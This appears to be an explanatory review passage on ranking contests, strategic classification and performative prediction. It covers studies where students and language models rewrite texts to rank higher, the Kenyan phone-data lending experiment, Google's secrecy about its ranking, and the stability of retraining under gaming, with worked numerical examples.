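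But the model calculates searchers' benefit from the engine's own similarity scores, and publishers earn according to that benefit. The proof therefore does not cover a publisher who games the scores, which is a problem for scoring rules designed in anticipation of manipulation.

### Language models as authors

Student contests are slow, and organisers cannot easily repeat one with a different ranking function. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator in which language models write the texts. In each round, a model receives the query, its own current text and examples from recent rankings, then writes a new version. All the simulated authors in a contest use the same small model but have different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

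Mordo and colleagues compared 30-round contests between four copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a seven-round contest between groups of four students. Texts grew more alike in both, and the models' texts were more similar to one another than the students' were. The models did only slightly more outright copying. Over seven rounds, the student groups averaged 3.8 distinct texts out of four, and the models averaged 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt.

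The choice of model mattered more. With Google's Gemma 2 and five authors, only about half the texts were still distinct once the contest settled. Prompting Llama not to copy competing texts reduced copying, but human judges graded its texts somewhat lower for quality and relevance.

Changing the ranking function made hardly any difference, but Mordo and colleagues tried only three functions. All three scored how closely a text matched the query, without rewarding variety. A designer might still be able to influence authors through a different kind of ranking function.

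Wins were less evenly shared among students than among models. The best student in each group won 2.62 times an equal share of the rounds, compared with 1.4 times for the best model. Part of this gap arises because the students' contests were shorter. If each round's winner were picked at random, the luckiest of four players would win about 1.8 times an equal share over seven rounds, but only about 1.4 times over 30. The best students therefore did better than luck alone would explain, while the models' wins were about as uneven as chance would produce, as expected for four copies of the same model.

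People who write with AI tools may produce more varied texts than people who write alone. Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues ran contests with 84 students, 30 topics and ten rounds, and allowed AI tools in half of the contests. Texts from those contests were less similar to the previous round's entries. But the students still imitated winners, and 24 of the 44 prompts they shared with the researchers included at least one winning text. The similarity measure compares words, so a thorough paraphrase would count as new. Texts from the contests with AI tools were also slightly better. At least four of five judges accepted 71% of them as valid content, compared with 61% of the others.

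Language models have also competed against people. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes an earlier automatic editor that competed against students, and argues that web authors without such tools will be unable to keep up. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) entered prompted language models as bots in contests against people and reports that the method has merit. In the contests with 84 students, bots running GPT-3.5 took two of the five places in each game without the students' knowledge, and won some of the rankings. These results do not establish how a stronger model would do against a professional.

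The result may also depend on which model the search engine uses. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, found that a language model was better at promoting a text when the ranker used the same model than when it used a different one. An author who can guess the engine's model may therefore gain an advantage without writing a better text.

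### From the classroom to the web

These contests are much simpler than web search. Between four and six authors write plain text for queries they know, and they see the effect of every edit in the next round. Web publishers often have far more rivals, must guess which queries matter, and can buy links instead of rewriting their text. The organisers meant the edits to be harmless, so we can learn little from the contests about how spam spreads. Raifer and colleagues also rewarded students for moving away from the example text they started with, whereas most real publishers have something particular to say and would not change it much.

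In *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020), Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland looked for the same pattern on real pages. They ranked pages from ClueWeb09, a large collection of web pages from 2009, for 200 queries using a standard word-based method. After filtering out likely spam, they kept the top 50 for each query, which gave them 9,986 different pages. The Internet Archive had 2008 copies of about three-quarters of these, so the researchers could reconstruct a ranking for each month of that year.

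Pages that reached first place after at least three months in lower positions had become more similar to the previous month's top page. Over the year, pages also came to use more of the query's words, and their vocabulary became less varied than in most earlier months. Raifer and colleagues had found the same changes in the students' texts.

Vasilisky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that publishers were trying to rank for these queries. Their selection of pages could also have produced some of the pattern. They picked pages whose words matched a query well in 2009, so earlier versions would tend to match it less well even if no publisher had been thinking about search engines. A page that rises to the top of a word-based ranking will also tend to resemble the previous top page, because both match the same query. The archive held few copies, with a median of two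 per page for the year, so the top-ranked page could change simply because a page had no copy that month.

The study is therefore consistent with copying on the real web, but cannot show that it happened. To separate deliberate imitation from these other causes, researchers would need to know which queries the publishers cared about and what rankings they saw. Search companies' logs could supply some of that information.

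## Designing a score that people will try to game

The authors in the ranking contests adapted to whatever scoring rule they faced. A designer who expects people to adapt can allow for it when choosing the rule. Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. They usually study it in a simpler setting than ranking, where the designer either accepts or refuses each person, as lenders do with loan applicants and universities do with prospective students.

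### Judging a rule after people respond

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a university used the number of books to choose its students, parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, since books are fairly cheap.

In the model, the designer first publishes a rule f, which gives 1 to the features it accepts and 0 to those it refuses. A person with features x can change them to y at a manipulation cost of c(x, y), and picks the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible. Call this best response Δ(x). The designer wants the rule with the highest value of

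P[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features. (Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version, but the reasoning is the same.) The model therefore judges a rule by the decisions it produces after everyone has responded. It also treats every change as gaming, because buying books does not alter h(x).

Finding a good rule is easy if the cost function is *separable*, which means that it has the form

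c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

and that everyone has at least one option that costs nothing. This holds whenever each set of features has a price and people pay the difference. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free.

With such costs, a rule's effect depends only on the lowest value of c₂ among the features it accepts. Anyone who wants to be accepted will aim for features with that value, and c₁(x) determines whether they are within reach. The designer therefore only has to choose a cut-off on c₂. A program can take a sample of people whose correct decisions are known, count the mistakes each cut-off would cause after everyone responded to it, and choose the cut-off with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the resulting rule is almost as accurate as any published rule could be.

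That may still not be very accurate, because two people with the same c₁ will both get in or both stay out under any rule, even if only one is qualified. A feature that anyone can change without effort or expense is useless to the designer, even if it predicted the outcome well in the past.

Hardt and colleagues prove that without separability, finding a nearly optimal rule is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. This is true even if the cost function behaves like an ordinary distance and the designer knows the correct decision for every person. The problem is hard because accepting one set of features also lets in everyone who finds it worthwhile to change their features to match. Each choice admits a different mixture of qualified and unqualified people, and the mixtures overlap, so the designer has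 to consider combinations of choices. But the proof concerns the worst case and a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it leaves open whether a designer could quickly find a rule within, say, 5% of the best.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily make a message longer but would lose money by removing a web address. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. However, the gaming was simulated, and they call their cost figures "rather arbitrary".

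### One cut-off and two prices

Suppose that 1,000 people have values of a feature x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the 400 with at least 0.6 are qualified. Each person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 5 per unit by which they raise x. People will therefore raise x by up to 0.2 to get in, assuming they do so even when they would only break even. If the designer sets the cut-off at 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.4 or above gets in, including 200 unqualified people. If the cut-off is 0.8, only people who start at 0.6 or above get in, so the rule admits exactly the qualified.

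Now suppose half the people, qualified and unqualified alike, spend only 2.5 per unit, so they can raise x by up to 0.4. The designer needs a cut-off of 1.0 to keep out the unqualified people in this half. Those who spend 5 per unit can then reach the cut-off only if they start at 0.8 or above, so some qualified people among them cannot get in.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people admitted | Qualified people refused |
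|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100 |

Any single cut-off between 0.8 and 1.0 produces 100 mistakes, and any other produces more. Using 0.8 for one half of the people and 1.0 for the other would produce none. But the designer would have to know who can game the score more easily, and those people have no reason to reveal it.

Unequal costs can also help the designer. If the cost were 2.5 for the qualified and 5 for the unqualified, any cut-off from 0.8 to 1.0 would separate them perfectly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives a simulated example in which manipulation improves predictions because costs differ in this way. Economists call this signalling. A costly act is informative if it costs less for the people the designer wants than for others.

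The guarantee for separable costs doesn't cover the case with two prices, because it assumes that everyone has the same cost function. It also assumes that the designer knows that function. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) points out both assumptions and drops them. Its designer learns from people's responses to a series of rules.

Dong and colleagues also object to rules that work only if honest people game them. A spam filter might be most accurate when legitimate senders rewrite their messages to get past it, but many would never think of doing so. In the example with one price, if the qualified people did not change x, a cut-off of 0.8 would refuse 200 of them, as many mistakes as the original cut-off of 0.6 produced.

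One person's gaming may also affect how expensive or risky it is for others to game the score. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) note in *Strategic Classification with Externalities* that books would not stay cheap if every parent bought enough to fill an attic. Similarly, a university might not notice a few applicants who falsely claimed to be top of their class, but might start checking if many from one school did.

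### What the qualified pay

A cut-off that admits exactly the right people can still make them spend a lot to get in. If everyone must spend 5 to raise their score by one unit and the cut-off is 0.8, the 200 qualified people who start between 0.6 and 0.8 spend an average of 0.5 each. They spend 100 in total, a quarter of what all 400 acceptances are worth, only to stay ahead of people who would otherwise imitate them.

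With a cut-off of 0.6, total spending is also 100, but all of it comes from unqualified people. In this example, raising the cut-off shifts the spending from unqualified to qualified people without reducing the waste.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted. Here the burden is zero at a cut-off of 0.6 and 0.25 at 0.8. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule more accurate than the one a designer would choose if nobody gamed also imposes a higher burden.

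The designer can choose an intermediate cut-off, such as 0.7, which reduces the number of unqualified people admitted from 200 to 100 and places a total burden of 25 on the qualified. Raising it to 0.8 excludes the other 100 but adds 75 to that burden. Milli and colleagues argue that earlier research considered only the designer's accuracy and therefore favoured the highest useful cut-off, and that an intermediate one will usually be better once the burden counts too.

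The burden can also fall unevenly. In the example with two prices, a qualified person who pays 5 per unit must spend twice as much as an equally qualified person who pays 2.5, and the gap widens as the cut-off rises. Milli and colleagues show more generally that disadvantaged groups can bear a heavier burden, and illustrate this with American credit scores. They note that even creditworthy Americans open extra credit lines to improve their scores.

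### Giving a feature less weight than the data suggest

A designer who gives people scores instead of accepting or refusing them can also rely less on features that people can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019) argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* for committing to this in advance. The more a decision depends on a feature, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes.

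A small model shows why. Suppose that x would equal quality if nobody manipulated it, so a designer relying on past data would give it a weight of 1. When the designer publishes a weight w, each person raises x by w times their gaming ability. As with the plumbers' pages, this does little harm if everyone games equally well. But if gaming ability varies, a high x may reflect either high quality or skill at gaming.

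Let quality have a variance of 1, and let gaming ability have a variance of 4 and be unrelated to quality. Once the designer has corrected for the average increase, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + 4w⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality. The second is the error from gaming, which rises steeply with the weight because a larger weight encourages more gaming and makes the score more sensitive to it.

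A weight of 1, fitted to past data, gives an error of 4. Ignoring the feature reduces the error to 1, and a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 0.50. Refitting the rule to the data people produce in response to a weight of 0.5 would leave that weight unchanged, but a weight of 0.4 gives a slightly lower error of 0.46.

Committing to a lower weight is hard. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.4, the feature is less distorted, and a weight of 0.61 fits the new data best. A designer who then raises the weight will bring back the gaming that the lower weight prevented. People who expect this will game more from the start, so the commitment helps the designer only if people believe it.

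### Rules that reward improvement

Hardt and colleagues' model leaves out improvement, such as a pupil studying because there is an exam. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who instead ask how a rule can encourage people to direct their effort well.

Suppose a pupil's grade combines an exam and homework. An hour of study adds 3 points to the exam mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour spent copying a friend's answers adds 4 points to the homework mark alone. If homework counts for 70% of the grade, copying adds 2.8 points an hour to the grade and studying adds 2.3, so the pupil copies. If the exam and homework count equally, copying adds 2 points and studying adds 2.5. The designer can give homework half the weight, even though it is easy to game, because studying raises both marks.

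Changing the weights does not always work. If getting an answer key raised both marks by more per hour than studying did, no positive weights would make studying the better choice for the pupil. The designer would have to measure something else or make the key harder to get.

To reward improvement, the designer also has to know what causes what, and past data cannot always show this. For example, children with more books at home might do better at school because the books lead them to read, or because parents who value education both buy more books and help with homework. Either explanation could produce the same data, but rewarding parents for buying books would help children only if the first were true and the children read the books. To find out, the designer could give books to randomly chosen families and see whether their children did better.

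A designer who only wants to resist gaming doesn't need that experiment, but still needs to know how difficult it is for people to change each feature. This is also hard to learn from ordinary data, because it depends on what people would do if the feature earned them money.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured such costs directly. Many lenders in Kenya analyse applicants' phone use to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers have learned to change how they use their phones to get larger loans. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, they paid people whose phone use made them appear to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

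Researchers working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app on their phones. The app recorded details such as the times of calls and texts, but not their content. The researchers also surveyed participants at enrolment about their actual income and other characteristics, and observed their normal phone use during weeks without incentives.

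In other weeks, the researchers offered randomly chosen payments for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text. They also held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants at enrolment, to imitate what people would learn over time. According to the appendix to a later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), some offers deducted money for a behaviour instead. Weekly payments ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings, though the maximum was 250 until October 2019.

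The model assumes that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs ½αd², where α is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns β per action gains most by changing it by β/α. With money measured in US cents, α was estimated at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls, so paying one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but fewer than two extra calls. The later appendix revises the estimate for making calls to 0.480 and gives 1.11 for receiving them. The higher figure for receiving calls makes sense because somebody else has to make the call. Some of the appendix's other estimates run into the billions, probably because people hardly responded to those payments.

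People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, a wider gap than the twofold one that made the single cut-off fail.

The researchers then compared two ways of setting the payments. The ordinary method, *LASSO*, is a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. The robust method chose the weights that would give the smallest error after people responded, given the estimated costs. To predict income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule reduced the weight on calls slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the weight on texts by nearly three-quarters, to 0.107 cents.

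In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed that they had a particular characteristic. The researchers randomised which rule each person faced and whether they could see it. The table gives each rule's typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars. The average weekly payment was about $3.

| Characteristic | Could people see the rule? | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
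|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income | Yes | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity combined | No | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity combined | Yes | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When people could see the rules, the robust rule's error for the three characteristics combined was 13% smaller than the ordinary rule's. Revealing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%, while replacing the hidden ordinary rule with a visible robust one increased the error by only 8%. Publishing a rule may therefore increase its error much less if the rule is designed to account for gaming.

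The groups were small, however. The income figures for visible rules come from 91 person-weeks under the ordinary rule and 74 under the robust one. People who could see an income rule made about 12 more calls than in weeks without a challenge, but the standard error was 9, so the true change could have been close to zero. The cost model was also inaccurate. It predicted an error of $4.66 for the visible ordinary rule on income, when the actual error was $3.87, and its prediction of $4.34 for the three characteristics combined was too low.

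The rules were also poor at predicting income and intelligence. Even without gaming, three phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence test scores. They explained 62% of the variation in phone activity, but that measure was itself a summary of how people used their phones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a published rule than of whether phone data can identify high earners.

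Few designers could afford to run weeks of paid trials, so Björkegren and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to estimate costs. They asked 177 people, including academics and Busara staff, to predict how participants would respond. Their answers implied costs that were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones. The later appendix also reports a survey of hypothetical questions, which implied that making a call was about 1.4 times as costly as sending a text, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even so, the model predicts that a robust income rule based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs. For intelligence, it predicts that the survey-based rule would be no better than the ordinary one.

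Rough estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change may be enough where the ordinary method fails badly. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show such a failure, gaming raised the ordinary rule's mean squared error from 0.27 to almost 4,000. The robust rule's error was 1.9 with correct estimates, and 10.8 when the researchers doubled the estimates and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the difficulty of changing another. A new tool that made gaming almost effortless would make the estimates wrong by much more than this.

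## What each side knows and how fast it updates

The models in the previous section mostly assume that the designer publishes a rule and people respond to it at once. But search engines hide most of how they rank pages, and site owners work it out gradually. Both sides also keep adjusting, often at different speeds.

### Google's case for secrecy

Google has long argued that secrecy keeps spam down. Manber (2008), then in charge of search quality, wrote on the company's blog that Google was secretive about ranking because of "competition and abuse". Rivals could copy a published formula, and site owners could game it. In the same post, which Google (2009) republished on another of its blogs, he called obscurity "never the strongest measure" but said that it helped. iTnews' *Google exposes search algorithm secrets* quotes him as saying that complete secrecy was "not ideal".

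Experts in computer security distrust systems that are safe only while attackers don't know how they work. According to The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog about search, its author raised this objection with Google's Amit Singhal at a conference. Singhal replied that relevance is subjective, which makes an open design harder. A ranking rule also lacks the secret key that makes it safe to publish a cipher, so anyone who knows the whole rule can calculate how to beat it. Matt Cutts of Google, quoted in The Noisy Channel (2010), similarly said that spammers who knew "every single detail" would find it easier to fill the results with irrelevant pages.

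After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered it to disclose information about its search index and share some user data. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google asked to suspend the data-sharing requirement during its appeal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* quotes a Google witness's statement that "fighting spam depends on obscurity". The witness warned that spam would increase if Google's spam scores leaked from a competitor that had received them.

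Google has a commercial reason to resist sharing its data, and none of these statements measures how much spam secrecy prevents.

### The 2024 leak

King (2024), in *Secrets from the Algorithm*, explains that Google accidentally published internal documentation in a public code repository. Google corrected the mistake on 7 May, but an outside service that automatically copies documentation had already saved a copy.

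According to ProMarket, the leak contained more than 2,500 modules describing over 14,000 attributes, which are features that Google may use in ranking. The documents did not give the features' weights, so ProMarket compares them to a list of ingredients without a recipe. A spammer who saw the attribute "siteAuthority" would learn that Google computed some kind of authority score for sites, but not how much it mattered or what would raise it.

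Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but said that some might be outdated or incomplete. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced a search consultant's claim that Google had denied using many of the features listed in them. The documents alone don't show whether Google used those features for ranking, since a company may record a feature without using it that way.

Even without a leak, outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. Every search shows which pages ranked highest, and the students in the ranking contests improved their texts by imitating the winners. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit records to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

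### When people have to guess the rule

A designer can do worse when people partly know the rule than when they know it fully. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who builds a rule to withstand gaming, as Hardt and colleagues recommend, but keeps it secret. People see some past decisions, estimate the rule from them and change their features to suit the estimate.

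Hiding a cut-off can lead the designer to refuse qualified people. In the earlier example, 1,000 people would each raise their value by up to 0.2, so a published cut-off of 0.8 admitted exactly the qualified, who started at 0.6 or above. Suppose the designer hides the cut-off and people think it is 0.78. Qualified people who start below 0.78 will raise their value only to 0.78, and those who start between 0.78 and 0.8 will see no need to move. The designer therefore refuses all 200 qualified people who start below 0.8, even though the guess was wrong by only 0.02 and just 20 people started within that range.

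Overestimating the cut-off does less damage than underestimating it. If people think the cut-off is 0.82, those who start between 0.6 and 0.62 will give up, so the designer rejects only 20 qualified people. Cautious applicants would therefore aim above their best estimate, which takes extra effort.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people must guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. It can be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces errors. For example, suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and publishing it would lead the designer to admit 200 unqualified people. If everyone thought the cut-off was 0.58, those 200 would stop short of 0.6 and the designer would make no mistakes.

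In the model, everyone whose result changes because of secrecy would have been accepted under the published rule. Secrecy therefore helps the designer if most of these people are unqualified and hurts if most are qualified. A rule built to withstand gaming already keeps out most unqualified people, so secrecy mainly affects the qualified. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the designer's error rate whenever the share of people affected is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct no more mistakes than the published rule makes, so when it changes more than twice that many results, most of the changes are new mistakes.

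They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, using the site's own risk scores as the correct answers. When applicants could see only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the designer wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants. Secrecy still added about 4 points when each applicant could learn from 4,096 decisions.

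In another simulation, applicants learned only from people near them in Prosper's social network. One woman, all but one of whose contacts had been refused, changed her details after studying their results and was refused a loan she would have got with her original details. Applicants with few or unrepresentative contacts are therefore harmed more by errors. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people learn only from others like themselves, and unequal access to examples leads to unfair results between groups. The paper itself belongs to research on designers who reveal part of what they know.

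Evidence from real people suggests the opposite. In the Kenyan phone experiment, both the ordinary and the robust rule were more accurate when participants could not see them. The simulated loan applicants always acted on their guesses, whereas real people who know little may not change their behaviour. If nobody in the cut-off example moved, a hidden cut-off of 0.6 would admit exactly the right people without burdening anyone.

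Keeping a ranking rule secret works best against people who cannot learn much about it. An optimisation firm with hundreds of clients can compare their results and run tests, while a plumber with one site has little data to learn from, so secrecy probably handicaps the plumber more.

### When people know only the old rules

University applicants often know last year's cut-off but not this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts m times as much as the one after it, so people consider only the latest rule when m is near 0 and remember a long history when m is near 1.

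In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by about 1/(1 − m), which is 10 if m is 0.9. A long memory hurts because people go on responding to old rules after the designer has corrected them.

Disguise can also multiply the designer's mistakes by up to the number of starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. Under a published rule, people who cannot get in have no reason to change their features, so the designer sees their true ones. When people don't know the current rule, some will disguise themselves even though they still cannot get in, and the designer learns less from each mistake.

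These results assume that the designer never randomises and that some rule would make no mistakes once people had responded to it. They show that hiding a rule can backfire badly, but not how often it does.

### When retraining settles down

Many designers deal with gaming by *retraining*: they refit the rule to recent data, which already reflect people's responses to the last rule. People respond to the new rule, and the designer refits again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove that this process settles if

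ε < γ/β

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the rule, or the most that the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The shift is the average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one set of data into the other.
- γ is the least curvature of the *loss*, the measure of error that the designer minimises. If γ is small, many rules do almost equally well, and a small shift in the data can move the best one a long way.
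- β is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when either the rule or a data point changes.

Suppose the designer changes the rule by an amount s. The data shift by at most εs, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεs. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεs/γ. Each refit therefore changes the rule by at most βε/γ times as much as the previous one. If that factor is less than 1, the changes shrink and the rule settles.

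For example, suppose the designer sets each cut-off at the previous round's average score, and that average is 0.4 plus r times the cut-off people faced. The average minimises squared error, so half the squared error can serve as the loss. Then γ and β are both 1 and ε is r, so retraining settles if r is below 1.

| Round | Cut-off if r = 0.5 | Cut-off if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
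| 1 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 3.39 |

With r = 0.5, the cut-off approaches 0.8, where the average score is also 0.8 and refitting leaves the cut-off unchanged. With r = 1.2, people raise their scores by more than each increase in the cut-off, so the cut-off grows without limit.

Retraining is more likely to settle if some of the data do not respond to the rule. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a fraction α of the data is unaffected, ε only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β). If a quarter of the people in the example ignored the cut-off, an r of 1.2 would in effect fall to 0.9. The cut-off would then settle at 4.0, but at that level those still competing would spend heavily to keep up with one another.

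Retraining can also make a rule alternate between two predictions forever. Suppose every driver avoids a road when an app predicts it will be busy, and takes it when the app predicts it will be clear. Each prediction makes the opposite one correct, so each retraining reverses it. Perdomo and colleagues give the same example in abstract form.

The weight on a manipulable feature can behave in the same way. In the earlier example, gaming ability had a variance, V, of 4. When people are responding to a weight of w, the weight that best fits their data is 1/(1 + Vw²). If V is 9 instead, retraining ends up alternating between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. The high weight encourages gaming, which makes the feature look almost useless, so the designer cuts the weight. People then stop gaming, and the feature looks useful again. After people respond, the mean squared error is 5.2 at the high weight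 and 0.76 at the low one, while a constant weight of one third would keep it at 0.56.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with credit records for 18,357 people. Applicants could change three features, including their number of open credit lines. Changing a feature by d carried a penalty of d²/(2ε), so doubling ε halved the penalty. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to settle when it was large. A new tool that makes gaming easier could therefore destabilise a retraining process that used to settle.

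The condition guarantees that retraining will settle for every problem with the same ε, γ and β, so retraining may still settle in a particular case where the condition fails. In the simulation, a version that adjusted the rule in small steps settled when ε was small, even though none of those values met the stricter condition proved for that version. However, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions about the loss or the data fails.

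### Settling on a worse rule

A rule that retraining leaves unchanged may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such a rule is close to the best if the data are not very sensitive to the rule used, but otherwise the two can be far apart. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives an example with two rules, here called A and B. The table shows how often each rule would be wrong on the data that people produce in response to A and in response to B.

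| Rule people responded to | Mistakes by A | Mistakes by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 25% |

A designer who starts with rule A makes mistakes in 20% of cases. Judging by the current data, rule B would make mistakes in only 5%, so the designer switches. People then respond to B, and its error rate rises to 25%. On the new data, A would be wrong in 90% of cases, so retraining keeps B indefinitely even though A was the better rule. To discover this, the designer would have to use each rule long enough to see how people respond, then compare the actual error rates.

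A designer who knows how hard it is for people to change their features can instead correct for the manipulation before updating the rule. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for doing this and proves that the designer will make only a finite number of mistakes, however many people arrive. Under two of the methods, people will also manipulate only a finite number of times. But the proofs require a clear gap between the true features of qualified and unqualified people. They also require the designer to learn the correct answer after each decision, and a search engine rarely finds out for certain whether a page deserved its rank.

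### The slower side leads

If one side updates much faster than the other, it can adapt fully before the other moves again, so the slower side has to choose its action with that reaction in mind. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues call the slower side the leader and the faster side the follower. A spam filter that stays the same for months is the leader, because spammers have time to tailor their messages to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers are the leaders, and they need messages that will still get through after the filter has retrained.

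Some ride-sharing drivers have learned to lead in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing program to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had risen.

When one side's gain is the other's loss, each side does at least as well by choosing second, after seeing the other's choice, as by choosing first. Suppose a search engine can check for only one of two tricks, and a spammer can use only one. If the engine commits first and the spammer finds out which trick it checks for, the spammer uses the other. If the spammer commits first and the engine finds out which trick the spammer chose, the engine checks for that trick and catches it.

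In other contests, the designer can do better by moving first. For example, a designer who keeps refitting the weight on a manipulable feature loses the benefit of committing to a low weight.

Zrnic and colleagues show that the reverse is also possible. In their model, people raise a feature, and the designer predicts quality by multiplying that feature by a weight. Suppose the best weight without gaming would be 1, and people can raise the feature by up to 2 units. If the designer leads, people raise it by the full 2 units whatever the weight, so the designer's best weight is 0.2. People then gain 0.4 from gaming, and the designer's loss, leaving out random noise, is also 0.4.

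If people lead, they know that the designer will reduce the weight as they manipulate more. Raising the feature by m gives a weight of 1/(1 + m²) and a gain of m/(1 + m²), which is largest when m is 1. People therefore raise it by 1, and the designer sets the weight to 0.5. People's gain rises to 0.5, and the designer's loss falls to 0.25. Both sides do better when the designer updates faster.

That result depends on people acting as a group. Anyone who raised the feature by 2 while everyone else stopped at 1 would gain more, because one person's data hardly affect the weight. The drivers who switched off their apps had coordinated, but thousands of competing site owners would find that hard. The model also assumes that the designer cannot subtract the average increase from everyone's score. Doing so would remove the problem when everyone manipulates by the same amount.

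Fast retraining therefore makes most sense against one exploiter or a coordinated group. When many separate people each take the rule as given, the designer may do better to choose a rule that discourages gaming and keep it.

### Exploiters who plan ahead

A designer who fixes weaknesses quickly also gives exploiters a reason to hide them. Suppose a spammer has found a trick that would earn $100 in an ordinary week and $1,000 in the week before Christmas, which is three weeks away. If the search engine blocks any trick a week after its first use, using this one now earns $100 and waiting earns $1,000. The spammer waits, and the engine's data contain no sign of the trick until that week.

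Now suppose the engine releases all its fixes together, just after Christmas. Using the trick immediately earns $1,300, so the spammer has no reason to wait. The engine sees the trick earlier and has more data to prepare a fix, but the spammer earns $300 more in the meantime.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, analyse this problem for one exploiter that deals repeatedly with the same designer and knows how the designer learns. The exploiter may accept a loss now to mislead the designer and profit later. It values each round's income at d times that of the round before, where d is less than 1, perhaps because it may leave before later rounds.

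Suppose the designer waits D rounds before using what it learns, and that the exploiter can earn between 0 and 1 in each round. Anything the exploiter does today can affect the designer only from D rounds onwards, and all income from then on is worth at most

dᴰ/(1 − d)

The exploiter will therefore never sacrifice more than this amount in a round to mislead the designer. If d is 0.9, the limit is 10 without a delay, and a delay of 44 rounds reduces it to about 0.1. The exploiter's behaviour is then close to its best response for the current round, which gives the designer more reliable data. With a more patient exploiter, whose d is 0.99, the delay would have to be 688 rounds to reach the same limit.

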